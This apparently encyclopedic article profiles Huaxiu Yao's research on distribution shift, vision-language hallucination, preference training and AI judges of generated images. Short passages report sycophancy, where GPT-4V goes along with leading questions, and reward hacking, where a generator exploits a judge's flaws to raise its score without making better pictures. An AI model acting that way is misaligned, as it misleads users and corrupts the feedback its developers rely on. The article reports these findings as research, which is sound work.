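# Huaxiu Yao on reliable and responsible foundation models

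## Huaxiu Yao's career and what he means by reliable and responsible AI

Huaxiu Yao is a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) who studies why large AI models fail and how to make them dependable. He received his doctorate in 2021 from Pennsylvania State University, where Zhenhui Li advised him, and spent part of those years in Eric Xing's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. He then worked as a postdoctoral researcher with Chelsea Finn at Stanford. He is now an assistant professor in UNC's computer science department and its School of Data Science and Society, according to his official UNC biography, *Huaxiu Yao*. His recent papers, almost all written with students and colleagues, argue that hallucination in image-reading models is an alignment failure, test the AI judges that developers use to train other models, and examine how alignment can weaken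 in agents that keep learning.

Most of this work concerns foundation models, which are large neural networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A vision-language model is a foundation model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. A model hallucinates when it asserts something that the image or the facts do not support, such as that there is a fork on a table that has none. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, as when a hospital adopts a diagnostic model trained on another hospital's patients.

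"Alignment" has two senses in this literature. In most writing on AI safety, it means that a model's behaviour matches human intentions or values. Modality alignment is narrower and means that a model's text matches what the image shows. A vision-language model that accurately described a stolen medical scan could have good modality alignment while doing something its makers would never want.

### Early work on distribution shift

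Yao's concern with reliability first appears in his Stanford papers, which deal with smaller models and simpler tasks. A model trained in the ordinary way learns whatever predicts the label in its training data, including cues that do not predict it elsewhere. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) give the example of a health-risk model that relies on age or gender and fails on patients for whom the association does not hold. Earlier researchers had tried to suppress such cues by adding penalty terms to the training objective, but their results varied considerably between datasets. The team's method, LISA (Learning Invariant Predictors with Selective Augmentation), alters the training examples instead.

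LISA builds on mixup, an older technique that blends two training examples into one. If the examples have inputs x₁ and x₂ and labels y₁ and y₂, the blend is

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Ordinary mixup blends any two examples. LISA restricts the choice by label and by "domain", meaning the background condition that might mislead the model (a hospital, say, or a colour). For each small batch of training data it picks one of two rules at random:

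- Blend examples that have the same label but come from different domains.
- Blend examples that come from the same domain but have different labels.

The paper's example uses coloured digits. The model has to distinguish low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). In the training data, 80% of the low digits are green and 80% of the high digits are red, so a model can do well in training by using colour alone. If the first rule blends a green 3 with a red 2 at λ = 0.5, the result is half green and half red but its label is still "low", so colour is no longer a useful guide. If the second rule blends a red 2 with a red 7 at λ = 0.3, the picture is entirely red and its label is 30% low and 70% high. The picture would be red for any λ, so only the shapes carry information about the label.

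Yao and colleagues evaluated LISA by worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and domain the model handles worst. On the coloured digits, ordinary training scored 0% and LISA scored 73.3%. On pictures of land birds and water birds, where the background is the misleading cue, LISA raised the score from 63.7% to 89.2%. On classifying online comments as toxic or non-toxic, it raised the score from 56.0% to 72.6%.

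Ordinary training is a weak baseline, though. GroupDRO, which optimizes directly for the worst group, reached 68.6%, 90.6% and 70.0% on the same three datasets. It beat LISA on the bird dataset, so the abstract's claim that LISA "consistently outperforms" other leading methods is a little too strong. Comparing LISA with ordinary mixup plus extra weight on small groups, which scored 71.8%, 85.6% and 66.1%, best isolates the effect of the pairing rules. By that measure, the rules add between 1.5 and 6.5 points.

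To check whether the model stops using the misleading cue, the team trained a second, simple classifier to guess the domain from the first model's raw outputs. On the coloured digits, it guessed correctly 83% of the time after ordinary training and 58% after LISA. On the birds, the figures were 95% and 90%, so most of the information about the background remained in the outputs. The team also proved that LISA has a lower worst-group error than ordinary training or ordinary mixup when the misleading cue is strong and data are plentiful, but the proof covers only linear classifiers on idealized, bell-curve data.

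LISA's gains were smaller on five datasets where the test domains were entirely new. It beat the next best method on each by roughly 1 to 2.4 points. On three of the five, the authors got their best results by blending examples with the same label regardless of domain, which they attributed to weak links between domain and label in those datasets. They also changed the backgrounds in the training photographs to make them increasingly different from the test photographs. As the difference grew, LISA's lead over the next best method rose from 1.2 points to 3.3, while its own accuracy fell from 81.3% to 37.5%.

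The method also needs examples that share a label, which Yao and colleagues say are hard to get in object detection and generative modelling. This seriously limits its use on the foundation models Yao later studied, since they mostly generate free text.

No one can collect training data from the future, so a model that works well now may fail later. One well-known model that forecast flu from web searches did remarkably well in 2008, but by 2013 it was predicting double the true incidence. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) built *Wild-Time*, a benchmark for this kind of gradual change, from five datasets and six tasks. In the main test, they trained a model on data from before a cut-off date and scored it on later data. With a dataset of yearbook portraits, for example, they trained on photographs from 1930 up to 1970 and tested on those from later decades. A second test imitated a company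 that updates its model regularly, and scored each version only on the next few periods. Most of its results agreed with those of the main test.

| Task | Same period as training | Later period, ordinary training | Later period, LISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from US yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 83.7 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 52.3 |
| Hospital readmission within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 56.9 |
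| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 76.3 |
| Topic of a news article from its headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| Field of a research preprint from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 47.8 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for deaths in hospital, where Yao and colleagues used a ranking measure (the area under the ROC curve) because deaths are rare. The abstract reports an average drop of 20%, but the drop in the table for ordinary training is smaller. Those losses range from 4 to 18.5 points and average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score. None of these numbers show how much performance usually drops over time, because Yao and colleagues included a dataset in the benchmark only if performance on it dropped substantially.

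The more durable finding is that none of the 13 methods the team tried was consistently more robust than ordinary training. LISA, which Yao and Finn had published with other colleagues earlier that year, did better than ordinary training on three tasks and worse on three. Its gains on the yearbook and mortality tasks were smaller than the variation between repeated runs of ordinary training. Evidently, a method that weakens a known misleading cue may not help when the cues change over time.

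Other papers by Yao and his collaborators tackled related weaknesses. *C-Mixup* (2022) adapts blending to numerical predictions by favouring pairs of examples with similar values. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best layers to retrain depend on the type of shift. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) handles training data that fit more than one rule, and *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (Choi, Tajwar and Lee, 2023) trains models to abstain on unfamiliar inputs. Yao also helped to organize workshops on meta-learning, the study of models that learn how to adapt to new tasks. He had started in a more distant area with *Deep Multi-View Spatial-Temporal Network for Taxi Demand Prediction* (2018).

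### The agenda in the workshops and the survey

When Yao moved to North Carolina, UNC described his research as "building reliable and responsible large-scale AI models". Two workshops and a long survey use the same two adjectives in their titles, and his role varied among them.

Yao was most prominent in the first workshop, held on 11 May 2024 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR 2024). He is listed first among its nine organizers and calls himself the lead organizer on his homepage. The organizers asked how to recognize unreliable behaviour in foundation models. Their examples included reliance on spurious features, which is the problem LISA addresses, hallucination, and oversensitivity to the wording of a prompt. They also asked about causes, design principles, theoretical guarantees and how to predict the consequences of misuse. Their topics included aligning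 models "with potentially superhuman capabilities" to human values.

A second workshop followed on 19 July 2025 at ICML (2025), the International Conference on Machine Learning. Xinyu Yang of Carnegie Mellon is listed first among the twelve organizers and Yao last, and the day began with Yang's *Introduction and opening remarks* (2025). The organizers grouped their questions under diagnosis, sources of failure, governance and adaptation to new settings. They also described the subject in more dramatic terms, writing of models that advance toward artificial general intelligence or even superintelligence. All twelve organizers share that wording, and it is hard to find an interview, talk or post in which Yao himself discusses extreme risk, regulation or a pause in AI development.

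*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), is the fullest statement of the agenda. Yang led the project. Yao is the last of about fifty authors and the paper lists his role as advisory, so he put his name to its definitions but may not have written them. The survey defines reliability as a model's "capacity to perform its intended functions accurately, consistently, and robustly", especially under difficult conditions such as distribution shift. It defines responsibility as "the alignment of a model's behavior with ethical principles and societal values", including fairness, privacy, security and transparency. If a model's function is to answer questions, one that correctly gives a private person's home address to any user who asks would be reliable by this definition but not responsible.

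Yang and colleagues then divide the field into nine dimensions: bias and fairness, alignment, security, privacy, hallucination, uncertainty, distribution shift, explainability, and the detection of AI-generated content. These do not all fit cleanly under one of the two definitions. Alignment with values defines responsibility as a whole but is also one of the nine dimensions. Modality alignment, which affects whether a model describes an image correctly, fits better under reliability.

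The survey limits its scope to models used as their developers intended, and leaves deliberate misuse, such as disinformation campaigns and cyberattacks, to a separate literature that the authors regard as complementary. The boundary is loose in practice, since one chapter covers attacks against models and the final chapter discusses election misinformation and fraud by voice cloning. Still, the choice explains the character of most of Yao's work, in which the typical failure is a model that gives a wrong answer to an honest user.

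The survey's final chapter examines how the nine dimensions affect one another, and its last section links four of them in a causal chain. When a model fails to recognize that data are unlike its training data, it answers with too much confidence and fills the gap with prior knowledge that may not apply to the new case, which results in a hallucination. Yang and colleagues add a second route to hallucination for vision-language models. When developers keep training a model on image and text data that change over time, the model can forget earlier knowledge and lose some of the links between descriptions and what they describe. This weakens modality alignment and increases hallucination. They suggest ways of retaining memory and methods of continual learning as remedies.

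This is a plausible account of how the problems could connect, and it makes the older work on distribution shift directly relevant to the newer work on hallucination. However, the section relies on citations and does not estimate how much hallucination arises by either route. It also does not resolve the hard case in which a model has no internal sign of its own ignorance, which the authors note often happens with unfamiliar data. The preceding section of the survey reviews attempts to train models to express doubt or decline to answer, but many of these methods rely on internal signs of uncertainty and have little to use when those signs are missing.

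Yao has since changed how he describes his work. By April 2026 his homepage gave his focus as "generalizable and adaptive agentic foundation models", meaning models that act as agents and adjust to new surroundings. It listed three directions: agents that keep adapting and evolving in unseen environments, better ways to fine-tune them for generalization, reasoning and alignment, and systems that combine people, models and skills. By then he wanted to build continual learning as a capability, whereas the survey recommends it as a protection against hallucination.

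## Hallucination treated as an alignment problem

Developers usually build a vision-language model from two separately trained parts, a vision encoder that turns the image into numbers and a language model that writes the answer. They then train the parts together on images paired with text. Yao and his co-authors argue that hallucination comes from the imperfect connection between the two parts. The encoder may capture everything on a dinner table and the language model's knowledge may be accurate, yet the combined model still reports a fork that is not there, because forks usually appear with knives in its training text. If so, improving either part would not be enough. Developers would also have to train the model to favour answers that fit the image over answers that merely sound likely, using the methods that train chatbots to favour the answers people want. The group therefore calls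 hallucination an alignment problem.

Yao is the last author of the four papers that develop this argument. Yiyang Zhou, who began as a remote intern at UNC, is a joint first author of each.

### Where invented objects come from

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, studied descriptions of photographs by MiniGPT-4, an open model. They found three patterns in the objects it invented:

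- The objects often appear alongside others in the description. A model that has learned that grass and sky go together may mention sky when the picture shows only grass.
- The model was less certain of them. The team measured uncertainty as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the word as it wrote it.
- They tended to come late in the description. The team suggests that early mistakes become part of the text from which the model predicts the next word, so errors build up.

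Co-occurrence is a plausible cause of hallucination, and it resembles the misleading colours in Yao's earlier work on distribution shift. Uncertainty is better read as a warning sign than as a cause.

The team used all three patterns to build LURE, a second model that corrects the first one's descriptions. To make training data, they had GPT-3.5 add plausible but absent objects to 5,000 accurate descriptions. They then replaced uncertain objects, and those mentioned late in a description, with a placeholder meaning "I don't know". LURE learned to recover the accurate description from the image and the altered text. When LURE is used on a new description, the same rules determine where placeholders go, and LURE fills or removes each one.

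The main measure, CHAIR, checks the objects named in a caption against a list of what the photograph contains, using 80 categories. CHAIR-S is the share of captions that name at least one absent object. LURE lowered CHAIR-S on all six models tested, from 26.8% to 19.7% on MiniGPT-4 and from 71.2% to 18.8% on mPLUG-Owl. It removed between 41% and 69% of the invented objects and less than 3% of the correct ones, so it was not simply deleting whatever looked doubtful. Leaving out any one of the three factors raised CHAIR-S on MiniGPT-4 only to between 21% and 23%.

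A second measure, POPE, consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. The original LLaVA, another open model, answered yes at least 95% of the time and scored about 50%. With LURE's corrected description in the prompt, it scored between 70% and 86%. Much of that gain came from having any description at all, since LLaVA's own uncorrected description produced roughly 60% to 80% of the improvement on the two of three datasets where the team tested it.

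In *Holistic Analysis of Hallucination in GPT-4V(ision)*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for similar failures in OpenAI's image-reading model of the time. They compared the model's accuracy on ordinary and altered versions of a task, and human annotators marked the answers.

| Alteration | Accuracy without it (%) | Accuracy with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The picture contradicts a familiar fact | 90.6 | 9.4 |
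| The question suggests a wrong answer | 96.2 | 12.1 |
| Several similar pictures appear together | 92.6 | 14.8 |

The researchers hid Saturn in one picture of the solar system, but GPT-4V described it anyway. In 93.1% of its errors on pictures of this kind, it gave the familiar fact instead of what the picture showed. This is the clearest support for the group's diagnosis. The other two rows fit it less well, because agreeing with a leading question looks like sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to go along with the user, and confusing similar pictures could be a weakness of vision.

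These figures are not everyday error rates, because Cui and colleagues built the test around 190 failures, with 131 successes for comparison. That selection probably exaggerates the contrast too. Telling GPT-4V that its answer was wrong and asking it to try again reduced hallucinations by about 17%. Asking it to reason step by step did little.

### Training on deliberate mistakes

LURE corrects the generated text but leaves the original model unchanged. The group's next method, POVID, changes the model itself through direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafael Rafailov and Chelsea Finn, who published DPO with others in 2023, also co-wrote the POVID paper.

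DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question. For an input x (here an image and a question), a better answer y₊ and a worse answer y₋, the loss is

L = −log σ( α log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − α log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] ).

π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets how strongly a change in probability counts. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose α is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one. The loss falls to 0.626. Only the gap matters, so the loss can also fall when both answers become less likely, provided the worse one loses more.

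The difficulty is finding good pairs. If a model writes two descriptions of a picture and a judge picks the better one, both may still be wrong. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, therefore started from answers they took to be correct and manufactured only the bad ones:

1. They drew 17,000 examples at random from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a dataset that LLaVA's developers had used to train it, and treated the existing answers as the preferred responses.
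2. They asked GPT-4V to insert plausible errors into each answer. In captions, it added objects that often occur together or changed the attributes of objects and the relations between them. In reasoning tasks, it altered the steps and, where necessary, the conclusion.
3. After training on those pairs, they added visual noise to the images to provoke the model's own errors. At each word, the model saw the noisy image and the correct answer so far, and its most likely next word became part of a second dispreferred response.

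One photograph shows two men in a small boat with a television on board. In the correct caption, one man stands watching the television while the other rows. In GPT-4V's version, the men have fishing poles and the first man is sitting down to fish. A reader would expect fishing poles in a caption about men in a boat, so the pair of captions trains the model not to make that kind of guess.

The noise works in a similar way. After the words "a knife and", moderate noise in the picture made the model favour "fork" over "plate", although the picture showed a plate. Too much noise made it favour "pixel". The team generated these errors during training because the model's tendencies change as it learns.

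The combined loss puts both kinds of error on the losing side:

L = −log σ( α log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β₁ log [π(yₜ|x) / π₀(yₜ|x)] − β₂ log [π(yₙ|xₙ) / π₀(yₙ|xₙ)] ).

Here yₜ is GPT-4V's altered answer, yₙ is the model's answer to the noisy image xₙ, and β₁ and β₂ set how much each counts. In the Apple study *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) say the released code differs slightly, computing a separate DPO loss for each kind of error and averaging the two.

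| Extra training given to LLaVA-1.5 7B | CHAIR-S (%) | CHAIR-I (%) | POPE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 12.7 | 85.9 |
| Noisy images only | 50.4 | 9.6 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4V's errors only | 39.6 | 6.3 | 86.0 |
| Both | 31.8 | 5.4 | 86.9 |

Lower CHAIR scores and higher POPE scores are better. Zhou and colleagues write that noisy images helped on every benchmark, but using noisy images alone slightly lowered the POPE score. The final POPE score is also uncertain, since another table in the paper lists it as 86.3.

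These results are good evidence for the group's position. LLaVA had already been trained on the images and the preferred answers, so the main addition was wrong answers to avoid. If that was enough to halve CHAIR-S, the model probably already had much of the visual information but was failing to use it.

### Letting the model score its own sentences

Three months later, the group criticized its own approach in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024). They compared bad answers from GPT-4 with bad answers from LLaVA itself. In 500 samples, the probabilities LLaVA assigned separated GPT-4's bad answers from good ones more clearly than they separated its own. This made GPT-4's bad answers less useful for training LLaVA, because a model learns little from pairs it can already tell apart.

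Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR) therefore takes both answers from the model in training. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence, and each candidate s gets two scores. The first, R_T(s), is the probability the model gave to the sentence, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. Used alone, this would reward the very habit the group wants to correct, because a model that leans on text gives high probability to text-driven mistakes. The second score, R_I(s), measures how well the sentence matches the image. It comes from CLIP, a separate model that places images and text in a common space so that matching pairs lie close together. The combined score is

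R(s) = λR_I(s) + (1 − λ)R_T(s),

and the team set λ to 0.9, so the image score dominates.

The procedure keeps the best and worst candidates, continues writing from them, and adds up the scores for each finished answer. The answer with the highest total becomes the preferred response and the one with the lowest the dispreferred. After DPO training on these pairs, the improved model writes new answers to the same set of about 13,000 prompts, and the cycle repeats.

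CSR lowered CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 7B from 48.8% to 26.6% after one round, 21.0% after three and 18.3% after five. It raised POPE from 85.9% to 87.0% after three rounds. The image score accounts for only part of the improvement, since an existing self-rewarding method, in which the model picks the better of its own two answers, reached 24.0% on CHAIR-S without it. The image score seems to have mattered more on the larger 13B model, where CSR reached 28.0% and the simpler method 37.0%. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.9 in CSR lowered CHAIR-S on the 7B model from 40.8% to 21.0%.

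Zhou and colleagues also prove that adding an image score can help, but their proof is for a simple linear model and relies on the assumption that text has too much influence. In practice, the score is unlikely to catch details that LLaVA-1.5's image encoder misses, because that encoder is also a CLIP model.

Yao and collaborators developed several related methods. HALC (2024) changes how the model chooses words by comparing its predictions under different views of the image, without changing the model's weights. SIMA (2024) has the model criticize its own answers to produce training pairs. Anyprefer (2025) gives a judge model external tools to help it rank answers. GRAPE (2024) applies preference training to robots and ranks whole sequences of actions.

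### How well the position holds up

POVID halved CHAIR-S but raised POPE by only a point, partly because the two benchmarks count errors differently. CHAIR-S counts a caption as a failure if it names even one object that isn't in the image. If a caption names eight objects and each has an independent 12.7% chance of being wrong, about 66% of captions will contain an error. If that chance falls to 5.4%, the figure drops to 36%. Both figures are close to POVID's reported scores. Each POPE question covers only one object, so mistakes can't accumulate as they do in a long caption.

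Scores on POPE also seem to have a low ceiling. Most of the models that Amirloo and colleagues trained levelled off between 86% and 88%. They reviewed 100 of the wrong answers and found faulty or disputable labels in as many as 20. The other 80 or so were real mistakes, so bad labels do not fully explain the plateau. The uneven gains suggest that preference training changed how the models write long descriptions more than how well they recognize a given object.

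A model could also lower its CHAIR scores by writing shorter captions. The POVID paper does not report caption lengths, but shorter captions are unlikely to be the main explanation for its results. When Amirloo and colleagues trained the newer LLaVA 1.6 on POVID's pairs, its captions mentioned 73.5% of the objects known to be in the pictures, up from 68.1%. With CSR, average caption length fell from 89 to 83 on the 7B model but rose from 90 to 108 on the 13B model, and CHAIR-S fell sharply on both.

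The quality of the "correct" answers is a more serious worry. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote them for LLaVA from human-written captions and the positions of objects, without seeing the pictures. If GPT-4 guessed at a detail, POVID would train the model to prefer the guess.

The size of POVID's gain is also in doubt. The POVID paper starts the LLaVA model at 66.8% on CHAIR-S and reports an improvement of 35 points. In the CSR paper, the same model starts at 48.8% and POVID brings it down to 35.2%, an improvement of 14 points. RLHF-V, a rival dataset of human corrections, is well behind POVID in the POVID paper but ahead of it in the CSR paper. The CSR paper cites the POVID paper as the source of most of its comparison figures, but the figures in the two papers do not match.

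Other groups have found smaller benefits or a trade-off. In Amirloo and colleagues' tests on LLaVA 1.6, POVID's data raised the POPE score from 86.4% to 88.1% but lowered scores on two tests of general usefulness, from 80.9 to 78.6 on LLaVA-Bench and from 43.9 to 40.6 on MM-Vet. They found that the noisy-image method often produced nonsense, because it replaces words one at a time and can corrupt half of a phrase. Their own version also provokes the model's errors, but it hides parts of the image inside the model and lets it finish whole sentences. With 5,000 examples and no help from GPT-4V, it beat POVID's full dataset on most measures, though it did worse on a test of hallucination in open-ended answers.

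*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most damaging result, from a retest of the released POVID model. On the paper's version of CHAIR-S, the model scored 50.7%, against 55.7% for the original LLaVA. On AMBER, another test of image descriptions, 34.3% of its answers contained a hallucination, against 34.7% for LLaVA, and its accuracy on POPE's hardest questions was no better. Yang, Luo and colleagues argue that GPT-4V's errors differ from LLaVA's, so learning to avoid them does little good. Their argument overlooks POVID's noisy-image stage, which was meant to address that problem, but it agrees with what Zhou and colleagues had concluded when they designed CSR.

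Preference training in general does much better in the same comparison. RLAIF-V, which draws both answers in each pair from the model in training, lowered CHAIR-S to 16.0%. Yang, Luo and colleagues reached 13.0% with a method that first trains the model on GPT-4V's corrections and then applies DPO. Their model's answers also became more cautious, and the share of real objects they mentioned on AMBER fell from 51.6% to 47.9%.

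However, lower hallucination scores do not prove that a model is paying more attention to the image. *mDPO* (2024) describes training a small model on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. The version trained without images did about as well on a hallucination test, or slightly better. Evidently, a model can learn from text alone which kinds of answer tend to be right. The experiment did not use POVID's data, but it weakens the case that a better score means better modality alignment. Both of the group's papers include pictures of the model's attention shifting toward the image, but only for a few selected examples.

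Later methods try to make the model rely on the image. *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (2025) goes further than POVID, which adds noise to images, by using answers the model gives without seeing the image as the worse answer in each preference pair. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes another approach, which keeps the answer fixed and contrasts the right image with a wrong one, so that the preference cannot be learned from the text alone. CSR's approach has also had successors, and *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) places it in a growing group of methods in which models supply their own rewards.

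The problem persisted in 2026, though it looks less one-sided than the group's early papers suggest. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports tests in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, received conflicting evidence in text and in an image. The model strongly favoured whichever came second. DPO training made it somewhat less dependent on the image when the image came second, but even more dependent on the text when the text came second. These results show that a model does not always favour text, and that preference training can reduce one imbalance while worsening another. They do not directly test the claim that habits from training override the image, because both pieces of conflicting evidence were in the prompt.

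Most of the hallucination rates above are for models from 2023 and early 2024. Comparable figures for the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find, so it is unclear how often those models still invent objects.

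## Whether AI judges and medical models can be trusted

Preference training needs a way to tell better answers from worse ones. Calibrated Self-Rewarding relied mainly on CLIP for this. Developers of image generators often have an AI judge compare generated pictures, then train the generator to produce more pictures like those the judge rates higher. Yao and his collaborators hold that developers should test a model in the role it will play. A model that describes pictures well may compare them badly, and a judge's errors can carry over to any model trained on its judgments.

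### Testing the judges

*MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models judge generated images. Yao is the last author, and Zhaorun Chen worked on it as an intern in his lab. MLLM-as-a-Judge, an earlier benchmark by another group, used image-understanding tasks instead, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models.

Each item in MJ-Bench has an instruction, a chosen image and a rejected image, and human experts checked the reason for the preference. The items cover four perspectives:

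- Alignment, here in the narrow sense, is whether the picture matches the instruction. If the instruction asks for two cats, for example, a picture of three should lose.
- Safety covers violent, shocking and sexual content. For some pairs, the team took a prompt for a disturbing picture, removed its one or two most toxic words and generated an image from each version.
- Quality pairs set a clean image against one that is blurred or has a distorted face or limb.
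- Bias has no winning image. The judge rates how likely the person shown is to hold a certain job or study a certain subject, and the rating should not change with the person's age, race or gender.

A judge is correct on the first three when it scores the chosen image higher. Many judges often gave both images the same score, so Chen and colleagues calculated accuracy twice, once counting ties as errors and once leaving them out.

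GPT-4o's safety score rises from 35.3% when ties count as errors to 100% when they are excluded. The model preferred the safer image in about 35% of pairs, rated the two equally in about 65%, and never preferred the less safe one. Dividing the first score by the second and subtracting the result from one gives the share of ties, which was 86% for Gemini Ultra. When ties count as errors, the best safety judge was BLIP-v2, an older scoring model, at 44.0%, but it chose the less safe image in about a third of the pairs it did decide.

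To see what the scores mean in practice, the team used feedback from six judges to train six copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, with DPO. People then ranked the pictures the copies produced from 100 prompts per perspective.

| Judge | Alignment, ties as errors / dropped (%) | Human rank, alignment | Safety, ties as errors / dropped (%) | Human rank, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
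| GPT-4o | 61.5 / 62.5 | 2.50 | 35.3 / 100.0 | 1.89 |
| GPT-4V | 66.1 / 67.0 | 2.68 | 26.5 / 97.6 | 1.94 |
| Gemini Ultra | 67.2 / 69.0 | 2.54 | 13.1 / 95.1 | 1.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.1 / 55.9 | 2.62 | 13.4 / 78.9 | 2.10 |
| InternVL-Chat 1.5 | 55.3 / 67.6 | 3.05 | 6.3 / 60.0 | 2.35 |
| HPS-v2.1 | 47.3 / 70.1 | 2.35 | 18.8 / 41.3 | 2.39 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was the best judge overall, but its average lead was small. Across alignment, safety and bias, the copy trained with GPT-4o had a mean rank of 2.16, against 2.21 for the copy trained with Gemini Ultra (lower is better). GPT-4o led only on bias. On alignment, people preferred the copy trained with HPS-v2.1, a small scoring model that had learned from human preferences. On safety, they preferred Gemini Ultra's copy.

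Accuracy without ties better predicted both winners. HPS-v2.1 had the lowest alignment score of the six when ties counted as errors and the highest when they did not. The likely reason is that a tie gives DPO no pair to train on, so it wastes data but doesn't train the generator on a wrong preference. Scores without ties match the human ranking only loosely, though, since InternVL came third on alignment but last in the human ranking. Claude's alignment figures also look wrong, because its score is higher when ties count as errors, and counting them that way can only lower a score.

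The order of the images also affected some judges' scores. InternVL scored 75.8% on alignment when the better image came first and 34.8% when it came second. Its 55.3% in the table matches the average of the two, so it doesn't reflect the model's accuracy in either order. Qwen-VL-Chat showed the opposite pattern, scoring 31.1% when the better image came first and 73.0% when it came second. Chen and colleagues ran this check on only three open models. The third, Idefics2, was consistent but inaccurate, scoring 32.6% in both orders.

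InternVL was just as sensitive to the rating scale, reaching 27.6% on a scale of 0 to 5 and 75.8% on a scale of 0 to 10. GPT-4o stayed between 56.3% and 63.9% on all six scales the team tried.

### How far a judge's faults spread

HPS-v2.1 gives the clearest sign in MJ-Bench that faults pass from judge to generator. It rated the less safe picture higher in most of the safety pairs it decided, and people ranked the generator trained on its feedback last on safety. But that generator was only slightly behind the one trained on InternVL's feedback, and six generators are too few to establish a pattern.

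The training method also seems to affect how much harm a weak judge does. In a separate comparison, the copy trained on Claude 3 Opus's feedback had an average rank of 3.00 with DPO but 5.17 with DDPO, a reinforcement learning method. With GPT-4o as judge, the average ranks were 2.20 with DPO and 2.28 with DDPO.

In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), an image generator's performance dropped only slightly when the researchers flipped 10% of the judge's verdicts at random during training. But a consistent blind spot, unlike random mistakes, pushes the generator in the same direction every time. *RationalRewards* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its reward model, which learned from a larger model's explanations and inherits that model's weaknesses in areas such as fine-grained physics.

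A generator can also learn to exploit a judge's flaws, raising its score without producing better pictures, which researchers call reward hacking. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a training recipe that combines several rewards and penalizes the kinds of reward hacking its developers had seen. Their need for the penalty supports the group's worry about judges, but it also suggests that developers can contain some faults once they find them.

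### Newer judges and newer tests

The figures above come from the July 2024 preprint. The NeurIPS conference version, *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025), adds two perspectives, composition and visualization, and again ranks GPT-4o best on average, though that result is little help in choosing a judge now.

Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, collected 4,000 pairs of outputs from newer systems and had the judges compare each pair in both orders. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 76.3% of comparisons, GPT-5 on 72.2% and GPT-4o on 59.7%. They call GPT-4o "no longer suitable" for judging leading models. HPSv2, from the same family as the scorer that did well in MJ-Bench's human rankings, scored 54.7% on generated images, close to guessing. Hu and colleagues suggest that older scorers do poorly because they were trained on the output of earlier generators,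 which would be another case of distribution shift.

People agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but that figure exaggerates the gap between people and the AI judges. The team had discarded pairs on which nine AI judges nearly all agreed, which probably lowers the judges' scores. It had also discarded pairs on which people were unsure, which raises the human score.

The judges also strongly favored answers with images. In reasoning tasks where one answer included an image and the other was only text, GPT-5 chose the better answer 88.2% of the time when that answer had the image and 38.9% of the time when it did not. Gemini 3 Pro had a smaller gap of 17.9 points. Asking a judge nine times and taking the majority verdict raised accuracy by at most about one point.

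AI judges do much better on narrow questions. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash matched a human annotator on 93.0% of yes-or-no questions about what a picture contained. In *KnowVis* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people on 94.5% of single questions and 88.1% of whole cases. Breaking a judgement into small checks looks promising, though such checks cannot show which of two accurate pictures people would prefer.

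Published criticism of MJ-Bench is hard to find, but the data behind any such test can be faulty. *RubricRM* (2026) found mismatched images and wrong preference labels in GenAI-Bench, another widely used set of comparisons. MJ-Bench remains useful for its safety and bias tests, which Multimodal RewardBench 2 leaves to future work.

Yao's group extended the approach to video in *MJ-Video* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They gathered 5,421 pairs of videos with human ratings on 28 criteria and trained a small judge that weights the criteria differently for each video. The judge beat existing ones by 17.58% on overall preference. Its training and test pairs came from the same collection, which probably gave it an advantage over judges not trained on such data.

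### Medical models

Yao also co-wrote, with many others, TrustLLM, MMDT and AutoTrust, which test several kinds of trustworthiness in language models, multimodal models and driving models respectively. In other work, he and his co-authors found that editing a model's stored knowledge can introduce harm. His group's most sustained work on a single high-stakes use is in medicine, where a confident mistake about a scan could lead to a missed disease or needless surgery.

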